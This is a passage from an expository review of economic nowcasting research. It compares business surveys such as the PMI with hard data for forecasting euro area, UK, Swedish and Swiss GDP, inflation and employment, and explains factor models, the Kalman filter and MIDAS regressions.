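| Mid-July | June | May | Q1 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| End of July | July | May | Q1 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Mid-August | July | June | Q2 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| End of August | August | June | Q2 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Mid-September | August | July | Q2 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| End of September | September | July | Q2 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Mid-October | September | August | Q2 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
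| End of October | October | August | Q2 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

Adding the PMI to production lowered the RMSE by 27% at the end of July and 29% at the end of August, but by only 12% at the end of September. From mid-October, when production figures covered two months of the quarter, adding the PMI made the nowcasts slightly worse. Keeney and colleagues conclude that surveys are valuable because they are published early. The test covers only 37 quarters, including the collapse of 2008–09, so the small differences in the last rows may be due to chance.

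Since April 2016, Eurostat has published a preliminary GDP estimate about 30 days after the end of the quarter (Basselier, de Antonio Liedo and Langenus, 2017, *Nowcasting real economic activity in the euro area*). The official figure now appears around the date of the last row, so there is less time for hard data to replace surveys. Some surveys also come out before the end of the month they cover. A draft by Basselier and colleagues lists the ifo survey and the euro area manufacturing PMI as published about three weeks into the month.

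With a large dataset, these delays leave the newest rows of the data table incomplete. Bańbura and Rünstler (2006), in *A look into the factor model black box*, downloaded 76 monthly series for forecasting euro area GDP on 30 June 2006. Their list of publication lags implies that this many series had a value for each recent month:

| Month | Surveys (of 22) | Financial series (of 22) | Real activity (of 32) |
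| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2006 | 22 | 22 | 31 |
| April | 22 | 22 | 25 |
| May | 22 | 22 | 5 |
| June | 22 | 21 | 0 |

Forecasters call this pattern a *ragged edge*. Deleting the incomplete rows would discard half a year of survey results, because one energy series was six months late and the table would have to end in December 2005.

### How a dynamic factor model fills the gaps

A *dynamic factor model* takes the earlier factor model, Xᵢₜ = λᵢFₜ + eᵢₜ, and adds an equation for how the factor moves from month to month:

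Fₜ = aFₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here a measures persistence and u is the unpredictable change. Forecasters estimate the current factor with the *Kalman filter*, an algorithm that works through the months in order:

1. Predict this month's factor as a times last month's estimate. The variance of the prediction error, P, is a² times last month's error variance plus the variance of u.
2. Use the predicted factor to predict each series that has a published value for the month.
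3. Compare the predictions with the published values and correct the factor.

The filter skips any series that has no value yet. If no series has a value, it keeps the predicted factor and only the uncertainty changes. A second pass, the *smoother*, runs backwards through the data so that later figures also improve the estimates for earlier months. Quarterly GDP enters the table as a monthly series with a value in every third month, so the same algorithm handles both unpublished values and quarterly data.

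The difference between a released value and the model's prediction is the *news* in that release. With one factor and one release, the nowcast of GDP growth changes by

b × K × (released value − predicted value), where K = λP / (λ²P + R)

b is the effect of the factor on GDP growth, and R is the variance of the noise in the series. The weight K is large when the series is accurate (low R) and the model's estimate of the factor is still uncertain (high P).

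For example, suppose that the PMI equals 52 + 3 × (factor + noise), and that GDP growth is expected to be 0.3% plus 0.4 times the factor. Before the release, the factor estimate is 0.20, so the GDP nowcast is 0.38% and the predicted PMI is 52.6. The PMI then comes out at 50.8, which is above 50 but 1.8 points below the prediction, or −0.60 in units of the factor. If P and R are both 0.5, the weight is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The factor estimate therefore falls by 0.30 to −0.10, and the GDP nowcast falls by 0.12 points to 0.26%.

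This release halves the variance of the error in the factor to 0.25, so industrial production for the same month adds less information when it comes out. Suppose production is the better indicator, with a noise variance of 0.25. The table shows how far each release typically moves the GDP nowcast, in percentage points. Each figure is the weight times the standard deviation of the news, converted into GDP growth.

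| Order of publication | Survey | Production |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey first | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Same day | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Production first | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Once both figures are out, the nowcast is equally accurate in all three cases. But the survey moves the nowcast more than production does if it is published first, and much less if it is published second. A ranking of indicators by how much they move the nowcast therefore depends on when they are published as well as on their quality.

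### Surveys without their head start

Bańbura and Rünstler tested how much the surveys' early publication matters. They estimated a dynamic factor model with five factors and compared its nowcasts under the actual publication lags with its nowcasts from an artificial dataset in which every series came out at the end of its month. In each case they then left out either the surveys or the real activity series.

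Their main measure was the part of the forecast error that comes from not knowing the factors exactly, which the Kalman filter calculates. They also computed ordinary RMSEs for 1998–2005. Both measures are in percentage points.

| Date and publication lags | Factor error: all series | No surveys | No real activity | RMSE: all series | No surveys | No real activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
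| Second month of the quarter, actual lags | 0.070 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Second month of the quarter, no lags | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.071 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Month after the quarter, actual lags | 0.029 | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Month after the quarter, no lags | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

In the second month of the quarter, leaving out the surveys raised the factor error by over 40% under the actual publication lags, while leaving out all 32 real activity series barely changed it. Without the lags, the result reversed and the surveys became almost superfluous. In slides on the results, Bańbura and Rünstler describe surveys as "close substitutes to real data". In the version they published in 2011, they again conclude that surveys contain important information for GDP forecasts, but that a test shows this only if it accounts for the surveys'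 earlier publication.

The effect on RMSE is much smaller. Under the actual lags, the surveys lowered the RMSE only from 0.29 to 0.28 in the second month of the quarter, because most of the forecast error comes from movements in GDP that the factors do not explain. The surveys mattered more in versions with three or eight factors, where leaving them out raised the RMSE from 0.27–0.30 to 0.31–0.35. However, Bańbura and Rünstler did not re-estimate the model after removing series. A forecaster who had never had the surveys would have fitted a different model and might have lost less accuracy.

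### Why a Belgian study reached a different answer

Basselier and colleagues at the National Bank of Belgium ran a similar experiment and found that surveys stayed important even without the advantage of early publication. They collected 34 series from original press releases so that their four-factor model used the figures as first published. They updated the model about twice a month, and its RMSE for euro area GDP in 2006–15 fell from about 0.56 points at the start of the release cycle to about 0.22 at the end.

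They ranked the indicators by *standard impact*, the typical revision that a release causes, calculated as in the survey and production example. The euro area manufacturing PMI had one of the largest impacts. Its July reading typically moved the third-quarter nowcast by about 0.06 points. Industrial production for July, published in mid-September, still moved it by 0.07 points. Euro area production ranked fifth by total impact over all releases from August to mid-November and was the only hard indicator in the top ten. Headline consumer confidence had almost no effect.

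Basselier and colleagues then assumed that all hard data came out at the end of the month they covered. Euro area production rose to first place and German production to third, but the PMI was still second. The surveys in the ranking also still had a larger combined impact than the hard data. They conclude that surveys contain information that hard data lack, and suggest this may be because surveys are often forward-looking and cover more sectors.

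The combined impact is weak evidence, because adding up standard impacts favours whichever group has more releases. Successive revisions are uncorrelated, so their variances add but their standard deviations do not. One release that typically moves the nowcast by 0.20 points provides as much information as four that each move it by 0.10, since 0.20² = 4 × 0.10², but the four impacts add up to 0.40. The ranking without delays contains eleven surveys and only two production series, so the sum favours the surveys.

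The PMI's second place is more convincing, but it is based on a different measure from Bańbura and Rünstler's. They measured how much accuracy a forecaster would lose without any surveys, while Basselier and colleagues measured how much each release moves the nowcast with all the others still in the model. A release can visibly move the nowcast even if other series could mostly replace it. In the same-day row of the earlier example, the survey typically moves the nowcast by 0.10 points, but removing it would raise the error in the factor by only 15%, compared with 41% for production.

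The datasets also differ in ways that could explain part of the disagreement:

- Bańbura and Rünstler had 32 real activity series, which left less for surveys to add. The Belgian dataset had production, orders, retail sales and consumer spending for a few countries.
- Bańbura and Rünstler took their European surveys only from the Commission's programme, so they could not test the PMI or ifo indices that led the Belgian ranking.
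- Bańbura and Rünstler used changes in the survey balances over three months. The Belgian model used the balances as published, and so kept information about their level.
- The Belgian sample included the recession of 2008–09, while the other ended in 2006.

Data revisions are a less likely explanation. Using first releases should favour surveys in the Belgian study, but when Basselier and colleagues switched to revised data, their ranking changed little. (Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues compare data vintages directly in their work on recessions.)

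The evidence suggests that surveys have an advantage beyond early publication, but it is incomplete. A more direct test would be to treat hard data as available without delay, re-estimate the Belgian model without surveys, and compare the RMSEs.

Basselier and colleagues also tried keeping only the highest-ranked indicators, which made their nowcasts clearly less accurate. Series that hardly move the GDP nowcast can still help the model predict the ones that do, and when those predictions are poor, the model mismeasures the news in each release. A standard-impact ranking is therefore a poor guide to which survey series to drop.

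### Timeliness against quality at the Bundesbank

In *A note on the predictive power of survey data in nowcasting*, Kurz-Kim (2018) asked whether the answer depends on the state of the economy. He used 115 monthly euro area series, 38 of them from surveys, and tested the forecasts over 25 quarters from late 2010 to the end of 2016. He selected series with the elastic net and then summarised them in factors.

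To represent the trade-off between timeliness and quality, Kurz-Kim compared survey data alone, up to the third month of the quarter, with all 115 series up to only the first month. The full set stops earlier because hard data are about two months late. The table gives the paper's mean squared errors for this and some further comparisons.

| Information used | Turbulent: late 2010 to mid-2013 | Calm: mid-2013 to 2016 |
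| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveys only, to the third month | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| All series, to the first month | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Hard and financial data only, to the first month | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Hard and financial data only, to the third month (no delay) | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| All series, to the third month (no delay) | 0.13 | 0.11 |

In the calm years, fresh surveys alone did slightly better than older data of all kinds, but they did far worse during the euro crisis. Kurz-Kim concludes that surveys are more useful in calm times and that forecasters should treat survey-based nowcasts with caution in turbulent ones.

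This conclusion holds for nowcasts based on surveys alone, which few forecasters would rely on. At the end of September, a forecaster can use both surveys through September and production data through July. Kurz-Kim did not test that combination. The closest comparison is between the last two rows, where adding surveys to hard and financial data lowered the error in both periods, and by more in the turbulent one. But the mean absolute error in the turbulent period hardly changed (0.19 without surveys and 0.20 with them), so the gain probably came from one or two quarters with large errors.

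The exact figures may also be unreliable. Kurz-Kim used revised data and, for each type of month, chose among 250,000 elastic net settings by their errors in the same 25 quarters used to test the nowcasts, which makes the nowcasts look more accurate than they are. The published errors for the whole period are also larger than the averages of the two sub-periods imply, and Kurz-Kim does not explain why.

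### From surveys to output data at the Bank of England

The United Kingdom has published monthly GDP figures since 2018, so its forecasters eventually get hard data that almost determine the quarterly figure. *Nowcasting GDP at the Bank of England* (Moreira, 2025) describes how the Bank's staff shift from surveys to monthly GDP as the quarter passes. Euro area industrial production, by contrast, covers only part of GDP.

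The method uses *MIDAS* (mixed-data sampling) regressions, which relate a quarterly target directly to monthly data. It has three steps:

1. Nowcast GDP separately with each of nine survey indicators and with monthly GDP. The regressions for monthly surveys use six months of data but force the six coefficients onto a smooth curve, so that only four numbers determine them. The regression for monthly GDP leaves its five coefficients free.
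2. Average the nine survey nowcasts, giving more weight to those with smaller squared errors over the past two years.
3. Combine the survey average with the monthly GDP nowcast, using a weight estimated by regression.

Staff re-estimate everything at each stage of the release cycle, so the weight in the last step can change from month to month.

The reason for the shift is mostly arithmetic. Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be GDP growth in the three months of the quarter, and g₀ and g₋₁ growth in the last two months of the quarter before. Quarterly growth is then approximately

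⅓g₃ + ⅔g₂ + g₁ + ⅔g₀ + ⅓g₋₁

Growth in the first month counts fully because it raises the level of GDP in all three months, while growth in the third month raises it only in that month. If monthly growth rates are independent and equally variable, the share of the variance still unknown at each date can be calculated from the squares of these coefficients. The table compares this share with the estimated weight on surveys for the fourth quarter of 2024. The last column compares the method with a simpler one that pools all ten nowcasts in a single step, using weights based on past errors.

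| Days before GDP release | Latest monthly GDP | Variance still unknown | Weight on surveys | RMSE relative to simple pooling, 2005–19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180 | Two quarters earlier | 100% | 100% | 1.03 |
| 90 | End of previous quarter | 74% | About 80% | 1.00 |
| 60 | First month | 26% | About 50% | 0.94 |
| 30 | Second month | 5% | About 10% | 0.58 |

The RMSE of the full method fell from around 0.4 percentage points at 180 days to 0.3 at 90 days and just over 0.1 at 30 days. At 90 days, before any official data for the quarter exist, the surveys provide most of the information. Moreira's comparisons imply that a monthly GDP model with surveys had an RMSE about a third lower at that date than a simple monthly model without them. By 30 days, the full nowcast was almost identical to the one from monthly GDP alone.

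The large gain over simple pooling at 30 days shows why it helps to combine the surveys first. Suppose the monthly GDP nowcast has a typical error of 0.1 points and each of nine survey nowcasts has an error of 0.3. If the forecaster weights each nowcast by one over its squared error, monthly GDP gets a weight of 100 and each survey gets about 11. The nine surveys together then get half the total weight, mainly because there are nine of them. If the forecaster averages the surveys first, the average could realistically still have an error of 0.3 when the surveys' errors are very similar. The same rule would then give the surveys only 10% of the total weight. The problem would be much larger with 200 survey series.

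Moreira avoids regression weights when combining the nine survey nowcasts because the nowcasts are so similar. The Bank dropped an older model that used such weights after the weights proved extreme and unstable. Weights based on recent errors lowered the RMSE of the combined survey nowcast by only 3–4% compared with a simple average, and Moreira measured that gain on the same years used to examine the settings.

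The test used GDP figures as first published, with monthly figures before 2018 reconstructed from data on individual sectors. It left out two quarters in which snow and an extra bank holiday distorted the third month, and this exclusion slightly lowered every model's errors. The method was not much more accurate than an updated version of the Bank's older *bridge model*, which uses surveys to predict monthly GDP and then adds up the months. The method's RMSE was 11% lower at 90 days and 2% lower at 30 days. Since the pandemic its errors have been somewhat larger, at about 0.35 points at 90 days and 0.2 at 30 days.

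## Forecasting GDP growth: headline indices against detailed survey panels

A forecaster of GDP growth must decide whether to add survey data to a core model of past growth and hard data, and if so, whether to use only one or two headline indices or also the detailed series behind them. Early publication is a strong argument for adding surveys, because they are almost the only data on a quarter in its first weeks. But the headline index usually comes out at the same time as the detailed series or earlier, so early publication is not a reason to add the detail.

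Many studies compare a large panel with an autoregression, which combines the gain from adding a headline index with the gain from adding the other series. If a study also reports a model whose only survey series is the headline index, readers can separate the two gains by dividing the large panel's relative RMSE by that model's. For example, Lombardi and Maier (2010), in *'Lean' versus 'Rich' Data Sets*, nowcast euro area growth in the last month of each quarter. Relative to an autoregression, the RMSE was 0.64 for a model with past growth and the PMI, and 0.58 for a factor model with about 30 monthly series. Dividing 0.58 by 0.64 gives 0.91, so adding the PMI reduced the error by 36%, and using the larger panel reduced the remaining error by 9%.

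A test's benchmark determines which improvement it can measure. *Forecasting with Many Predictors* (2018), a Canadian study, uses 88 series from four surveys by the Conference Board of Canada and the Bank of Canada. Where possible, it keeps each answer option as a separate series instead of reducing the answers to a balance. The study compares its forecasts with those from an autoregression and from a factor model of standard macroeconomic and financial variables. Beating the factor model would show that surveys add information to hard data. Neither benchmark includes a headline confidence index, so these comparisons can't show whether the 88 series forecast better than a single index.

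### A survey factor in Sweden

Hansson, Jansson and Löf addressed both decisions in one test in *Business survey data* (2003; later journal version 2005). About 7,000 Swedish firms answer the survey, and the quarterly results for manufacturing and construction contain 58 variables. Hansson and colleagues discarded series with short histories, near-duplicates and questions about prices, then estimated one factor from five questions about the current quarter and another from seven about the next quarter.

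They put each factor into a small vector autoregression with GDP growth and forecast the 25 quarters from mid-1995 to the third quarter of 2001. The rival models also contained GDP growth, plus one of the following:

- One to four of eight macroeconomic variables, such as unemployment, wages and interest rates. There are 162 such combinations.
- One to four of the individual survey series.
- One ready-made index, such as manufacturing confidence.

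The table gives the RMSE of the seven-question factor model for quarterly growth, divided by the RMSE of each of these rivals. Hansson and colleagues published the inverse ratios. The "best" models are those with the lowest errors at each horizon, and no forecaster could have identified them in advance.

| Rival model | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
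| Median macroeconomic model | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.22 |
| Best macroeconomic model | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.59 |
| Median model with individual survey series | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.93 | – |
| Best model with individual survey series | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.06 | – |
| Manufacturing confidence index | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 | – |
| Construction confidence index | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.94 | – |

At the shortest horizon, the survey factor beat the best of the 162 macroeconomic models. One year ahead it did no better than a typical model, and two years ahead it was clearly worse.

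A headline index also provided most of the short-run gain. The ratios imply that the model with manufacturing confidence had an RMSE about 18% below the median macroeconomic model's, and the factor lowered it by another 7%. The factor from questions about the current quarter did no better than manufacturing confidence, with relative RMSEs of 0.98 and 1.02 at one and two quarters. The choice of questions therefore seems to have mattered more than combining several of them.

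Both gains are probably overstated. The "one-quarter" forecast is a nowcast, because firms had already answered that quarter's survey when the latest GDP figure was for the quarter before. Hansson and colleagues used the current value of the survey factor but only past values of the macroeconomic variables, even interest rates and prices, whose current values a forecaster would also have known. They also estimated the factor's loadings once, on the whole sample, which gave the factor some benefit of hindsight over a ready-made index. The calculations of Arunkumar and colleagues suggest that 25 quarters are too few to establish a 7% difference.

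The Swedish results support filtering the survey before using it. Models with individual survey series typically did worse than those with the factor, which fits the idea that much of the movement in any one series is specific to its industry. But the factor came from only seven questions, so the results are limited evidence about panels with hundreds of series.

### One index in 44 countries

In 2017 Garnitz and colleagues reported that a model with one of the main indicators from the ifo World Economic Survey forecast GDP growth with lower average errors than an autoregression in 35 of 44 countries and in all three country groups they examined. The most useful indicators were usually the economic climate index and expectations for the next six months.

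The 2019 version, *Forecasting GDP All Over the World Using Leading Indicators*, also reports that adding the indicators of a country's main trading partners reduced the errors further in more than half of the cases. This enlarges the dataset in a different way, and the noise in a partner's index should overlap less with the noise in the domestic one because the respondents are different.

The count of 35 countries somewhat overstates the evidence, because trying several indicators in each country makes it more likely that one succeeds by luck. The results are also not independent, because most of the countries went through the 2008–09 recession together. Still, a success rate of about 80% across such different economies would be hard to explain by luck alone. Forecasters in most countries can also easily construct the autoregression used as the benchmark.

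### The PMI against larger datasets in the euro area

Lombardi and Maier compared the PMI model with dynamic factor models for the euro area and 12 of its members. The smaller factor model used euro area series. Their appendix lists 31 of these, including eight from the PMI, and most of the others are hard data. The larger model added similar series for each country. The test therefore shows whether a broad dataset improves on one survey index, but it does not isolate the value of detailed survey questions.

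The table gives the factor models' RMSE for euro area GDP relative to the PMI model.

| Target and month of the forecast | 2000–07: euro area series | 2000–07: with national series | 2008–09: euro area series | 2008–09: with national series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current quarter, first month | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Current quarter, second month | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| Current quarter, third month | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
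| Next quarter, first month | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| Next quarter, second month | 0.82 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| Next quarter, third month | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

In the calm years, the factor models beat the PMI model at every date. In the recession they lost much of their advantage, except when estimating the quarter that had just ended. For those estimates, made when the forecaster had much of the quarter's hard data, their RMSE was 15% to 29% lower than the PMI model's.

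Adding national series did not consistently reduce forecast errors. In the calm years, they raised errors for the current quarter by 3% to 6% and lowered those for the next quarter by 1% to 6%. In the recession, the pattern reversed. Lombardi and Maier conclude that more data is not always better, and these figures support them, because a forecaster could not have known in advance when the national series would help.

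Results for individual countries were more mixed. Across all countries, datasets and dates, the PMI model was more accurate than the factor model in 74 of 208 comparisons in the calm years. In 2008–09, it was more accurate in 91 of 156 comparisons for the current and next quarter. The PMI model nowcast household consumption better, with the factor models' RMSE 14% to 40% higher in the calm years. For exports, which are more volatile, the factor models' RMSE was 4% to 25% lower.

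Foreign data were often useful here too. Lombardi and Maier estimated a factor model for each country using only its own series, and compared it with the model that used euro area series. The euro area series lowered the RMSE of nowcasts for Belgium by about 20%, but raised it for Greece by a third in the first month of the quarter.

Lombardi and Maier suggest that the PMI did relatively well in the recession because purchasing managers' answers change quickly, while estimated factors adjust more slowly. The first factor followed the PMI closely but was more persistent. When they extracted it from a dataset without the PMI series, it showed a shallower trough and a weaker rebound. This explanation is plausible, but the recession also suited the index because manufacturing was central to the slump. They note that a PMI model might do much worse in a domestic housing crisis.

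The number of factors also affected the results. All the figures above are for five factors. In the recession, the model with euro area series and one factor had a relative RMSE of 0.79 for nowcasts made in the first month, compared with 0.93 with five factors. For the quarter just ended, also forecast in the first month, the relative RMSE was 1.03 with one factor and 0.63 with ten. To get the best results, a forecaster would have needed different models for different horizons, with few past recessions to guide the choice.

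The test is also short, with only eight quarters in the recession period. Lombardi and Maier date the calm period 2000–07, but they also write that their first estimation sample ran to March 2005, which would leave about 11 calm quarters for an out-of-sample test. In the version that the European Central Bank (ECB) published, *Forecasting economic growth in the euro area during the Great Moderation* (2011), they date the calm period 2002–07. They also judge factor models slightly more favourably there, describing them as generally better than the PMI model, sometimes by a wide margin. They still found that factor models had considerable difficulty beating the PMI model in nowcasts during the recession.

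The PMI may also not have been the best headline index to use as a benchmark. Camacho and García-Serrador (2011), in *The Euro-Sting revisited*, compared the PMI with the European Commission's Economic Sentiment Indicator in a small factor model for euro area GDP, and the Commission's indicator gave more accurate forecasts. A large-dataset model that narrowly beats a PMI model might not beat one that uses the Commission's indicator.

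Many detailed series start late, which is a practical obstacle to using them. Bańbura and Modugno (2010), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of factor models on data sets*, adapted the expectation–maximisation algorithm to dynamic factor models with any pattern of missing values. The adapted algorithm can handle series of different lengths, frequencies and publication delays, and an extended version allows the noise in each series to persist from month to month. A forecaster can therefore include a detailed series that began recently without shortening the whole dataset.

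### Very large panels in France and the United Kingdom

The French Treasury (DG Trésor) used a much more detailed dataset of more than a thousand series, including survey results for individual subsectors. It reports that random forests and dynamic factor models nowcast GDP better than some traditional models early in the quarter, before the first hard data come out. Its staff selected variables before estimating the models, and found random forests suitable for choosing the most informative series at each date.

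The French comparison, however, changes both the method and the data. A random forest may beat a linear regression because it allows for thresholds, even if the thousand series add little information to the headline indices. To measure how much the detailed series help, the Treasury would need to run the random forest on the headline indices alone.

Anesti, Kalamara and Kapetanios (2021) compared many methods on the same datasets in a Bank of England working paper, *Forecasting UK GDP growth with large survey panels*. They forecast growth at monthly frequency, from one month to two years ahead, and compared large survey panels with indicators drawn from newspaper articles and with a standard macroeconomic dataset. They revised the paper in September 2024 and retitled it *Forecasting with machine learning methods and multiple large datasets*.

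Among the linear methods, ridge regression and partial least squares gave the largest gains at most horizons in both versions. Both methods keep every series, so their success fits the view that a survey panel consists largely of near-duplicates, and that averaging them improves forecasts more than selecting among them.

Among the nonlinear methods, support vector regression, which ignores errors below a set size and can fit curved relationships, did better at short horizons. Neural networks, which pass the data through layers of simple nonlinear functions, and random forests were more accurate at longer ones. The longer-horizon ranking matters less in practice because most of the gains came at short horizons and, according to the 2024 version, fell significantly after one year.

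Nonlinear methods were useful mainly during the 2008 financial crisis and performed much like linear ones in normal periods. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, which uses another large British dataset, also reports that nonlinear methods were the most promising approach during the pandemic. It notes that random forests can extrapolate beyond past outcomes if they include a linear part. Together the two studies suggest that nonlinear methods improve forecasts from survey panels mainly during crises, but two crises provide little evidence about which method works best in them.

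The two versions of the Bank of England paper give different impressions of whether to combine surveys with other data. In 2021 Anesti and colleagues wrote that adding macroeconomic series did not seem to add much predictive power. In 2024 they wrote that newspaper indicators contained similar information to surveys, but that using both gave more accurate forecasts at most horizons. Both findings can be true because they concern different kinds of data. Production and employment figures add little if they mostly match what firms have already reported. Adding newspaper text could still help by averaging out some of the surveys' noise, even if it measures the same signal.

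All these British comparisons are between whole datasets, so they are better evidence about whether surveys contain useful information than about whether the detailed questions do.

### Scoring the text of a survey release

S&P Global publishes each PMI with about two pages of commentary, including remarks from purchasing managers and the company's own assessment. De Bondt and Sun, in *Enhancing GDP nowcasts with ChatGPT* (2025), tested whether this text helps nowcast euro area GDP. They gave ChatGPT the early ("flash") release for each month since January 2008, asked it to score economic activity from −4 (contracting significantly) to +4 (expanding significantly), and averaged the scores over each quarter.

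Their benchmarks were much stronger than an autoregression. One was the nowcast in the ECB and Eurosystem staff projections, which includes expert judgement. The other was Eurostat's first official estimate of GDP. The main regression is

yₜ = nₜ + βsₜ + εₜ

where y is GDP growth in the latest data, n is the benchmark and s is the text score. Since the coefficient on n is fixed at one, the forecaster estimates only β, which measures how far the text should move the benchmark.

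In the full sample, from 2008 to mid-2024, β was 0.08 for the staff projections, significant at the 10% level, and 0.03 for the first estimate, which was not significant. Without four extreme quarters in 2009 and 2020, β was 0.05 for the staff projections and 0.04 for the first estimate, the latter significant at the 1% level. With these smaller-sample coefficients, a score of +2 would raise either benchmark by roughly 0.1 percentage points.

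Text can add to the headline index for at least two reasons. Managers' remarks contain information that their tick-box answers do not. The release also describes orders, jobs, prices and differences between sectors, so the text score may be a way to use these details while estimating only one coefficient. De Bondt and Sun also stress services, which make up about 73% of the composite PMI but have little official data available when Eurostat makes its first estimate.

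The text score had a correlation of 0.85 with the composite output PMI, so their effects are hard to separate. When de Bondt and Sun put both into the regression, the text score usually kept a positive coefficient, while the PMI often had a negative one. They conclude that the PMI adds nothing to the text, but the evidence is mixed. Their preferred regression has no constant, so an index that stays near 50 partly acts as one. With a constant, neither the text nor the PMI was significant against the staff projections under ordinary least squares, though the text was significant under a method that gives less weight to outliers.

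Timing further weakens the case against the staff projections. ECB staff make their nowcast when only two months of PMI results are out. When the ordinary regressions used the text from those two months, β was no longer significant.

The out-of-sample test covers 2016 to 2024. From 2016 to 2022, adding the text score lowered the RMSE by 8% to 9% against the staff projections and by 17% to 18% against Eurostat's first estimate. De Bondt and Sun round this to "about 20%" in the abstract. In 2023 and 2024 the text score made the nowcasts worse. They attribute this to unusually small errors in the benchmarks, especially in the first estimate, and note that the errors with the text score were also small in absolute terms. But a forecaster at the end of 2022 could not have known to stop using the score, so the results without those two years are too favourable.

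Lookahead bias is another possible explanation, because the gain disappeared in the last years of the test, which ChatGPT's training would have covered least. Two years are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### Why the results conflict

Studies across countries fairly consistently find that a survey index improves nowcasts of GDP. Adding more series to a good headline index brings smaller and less reliable gains, and few tests separate the effect of detailed survey questions from that of other added data. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compared different things.

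How much a survey index improves a GDP forecast depends mostly on the benchmark. Almost any timely index should beat an autoregression, but a core model with many hard series is much harder to improve on, as the Swiss null result for GDP illustrates. Even a small lasting gain over the ECB staff projections or Eurostat's first estimate would be impressive.

The quality of the headline index has a similar effect. Take the earlier example of a noisy measure of a signal that has a variance of 1 and would explain half the variance of GDP growth. Suppose that a factor from a detailed panel has a noise variance of 0.20, and ignore the error from estimating its weights:

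| Headline index | Noise variance | Share of GDP variance explained | Relative RMSE of the detailed factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 0.25 | 40% | 0.99 |
| Poor | 1.00 | 25% | 0.88 |

The same panel lowers the RMSE by 1% in one country and 12% in the other only because the benchmark indices differ. Similarly, in Sweden, the factor from seven questions lowered the RMSE at one quarter by 7% against manufacturing confidence and by 19% against construction confidence. Forecasters in a country with a well-designed composite index can therefore expect less improvement from detailed survey data than those whose headline index covers one sector or weights its questions badly.

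Researchers can find large gains for the current quarter and none for next year because survey answers about current business become less informative as the forecast horizon lengthens. These answers help to predict later growth mainly because business conditions persist. Lombardi and Maier estimated persistence of 0.88 for the PMI and 0.93 for their first factor. If these are monthly figures for a first-order autoregression, today's PMI explains about 46% of the variance in the PMI three months ahead but only 5% a year ahead. For the factor, the shares are 65% and 18%. Measuring today's conditions more precisely cannot help much once those conditions have largely faded. This is consistent with the British gains falling after a year and with the Swedish survey factor forecasting less accurately than macroeconomic models at two years.

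Differences in sample period are harder to deal with, because a model's relative RMSE depends partly on the shocks that hit the economy in that period. The PMI model did relatively well in 2008–09, while Kurz-Kim found that nowcasts from surveys alone were at their worst during the euro crisis a few years later. One possible reason is that the first slump centred on manufacturing and world trade, which purchasing managers see directly, while the second began with government debt and banks. Over longer periods, as de Bondt and Saiz note, the composite PMI has tended to correlate strongly with euro area growth, though its reliability since the pandemic is less certain.

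## Forecasting inflation, employment and unemployment

Surveys help forecast GDP growth largely because official figures for the current quarter arrive late. Consumer price data come out much sooner, and the unemployment rate changes so slowly that its last value is a good forecast. Survey series that improve a GDP nowcast may therefore add little to forecasts of inflation and unemployment, or may help at a different horizon.

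### Why the answer can differ by target

At the beginning of July, a Swiss forecaster already knows consumer prices for the whole second quarter but has to wait until September for that quarter's GDP and employment. Kaufmann and Scheufele tested how much the latest survey answers help, given these release dates, by removing the last quarter of answers from a factor model of survey and hard data. One quarter ahead, including them lowered the RMSE by 13% for GDP growth and 15% for employment growth, but by only 2% for inflation. Only the 43% reduction for the output gap was statistically significant.

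Statistical offices revise consumer price data very little, apart from seasonal adjustment. A test on today's inflation data is therefore close to a real-time test, unlike one on GDP or employment.

Past inflation is a strong benchmark because much of what moves inflation from month to month is temporary. One common model splits inflation π into a slow trend τ and noise η:

πₜ = τₜ + ηₜ, with τₜ = τₜ₋₁ + uₜ

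The forecast for every future month is the latest estimate of the trend. Survey answers can improve this forecast only if they help predict a change in the trend or upcoming noise, such as a jump in the oil price.

Unemployment is so persistent that the usual measures of fit are misleading. Suppose the monthly rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a correlation of 0.99 with its value a month earlier. Last month's rate then explains 98.0% of the variance and leaves a typical error of 0.21 points. A survey question that explained a fifth of the remaining variance would raise the share explained only to 98.4%, but it would lower the RMSE by 11%. A question that closely follows the level of unemployment can add nothing for a forecaster who already knows last month's rate.

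### What the Swiss surveys added to hard data

Kaufmann and Scheufele summarised their 150 survey series and 52 hard series in up to three factors. They regressed each target on the factors and up to three quarterly lags, and used an information criterion to choose which to keep. They then removed part of the data, re-estimated the factors and compared the share of variance explained (R²).

| Data used | Inflation | GDP growth | Employment growth | Output gap |
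| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surveys and hard data | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Hard data only | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Surveys only | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Surveys added information on every target except GDP growth. Surveys alone explained 54% of the variance of GDP growth, but the hard data already contained that information. The regressions did not account for publication delays, so this result agrees with Bańbura and Rünstler's finding that surveys add almost nothing for GDP once hard data are available.

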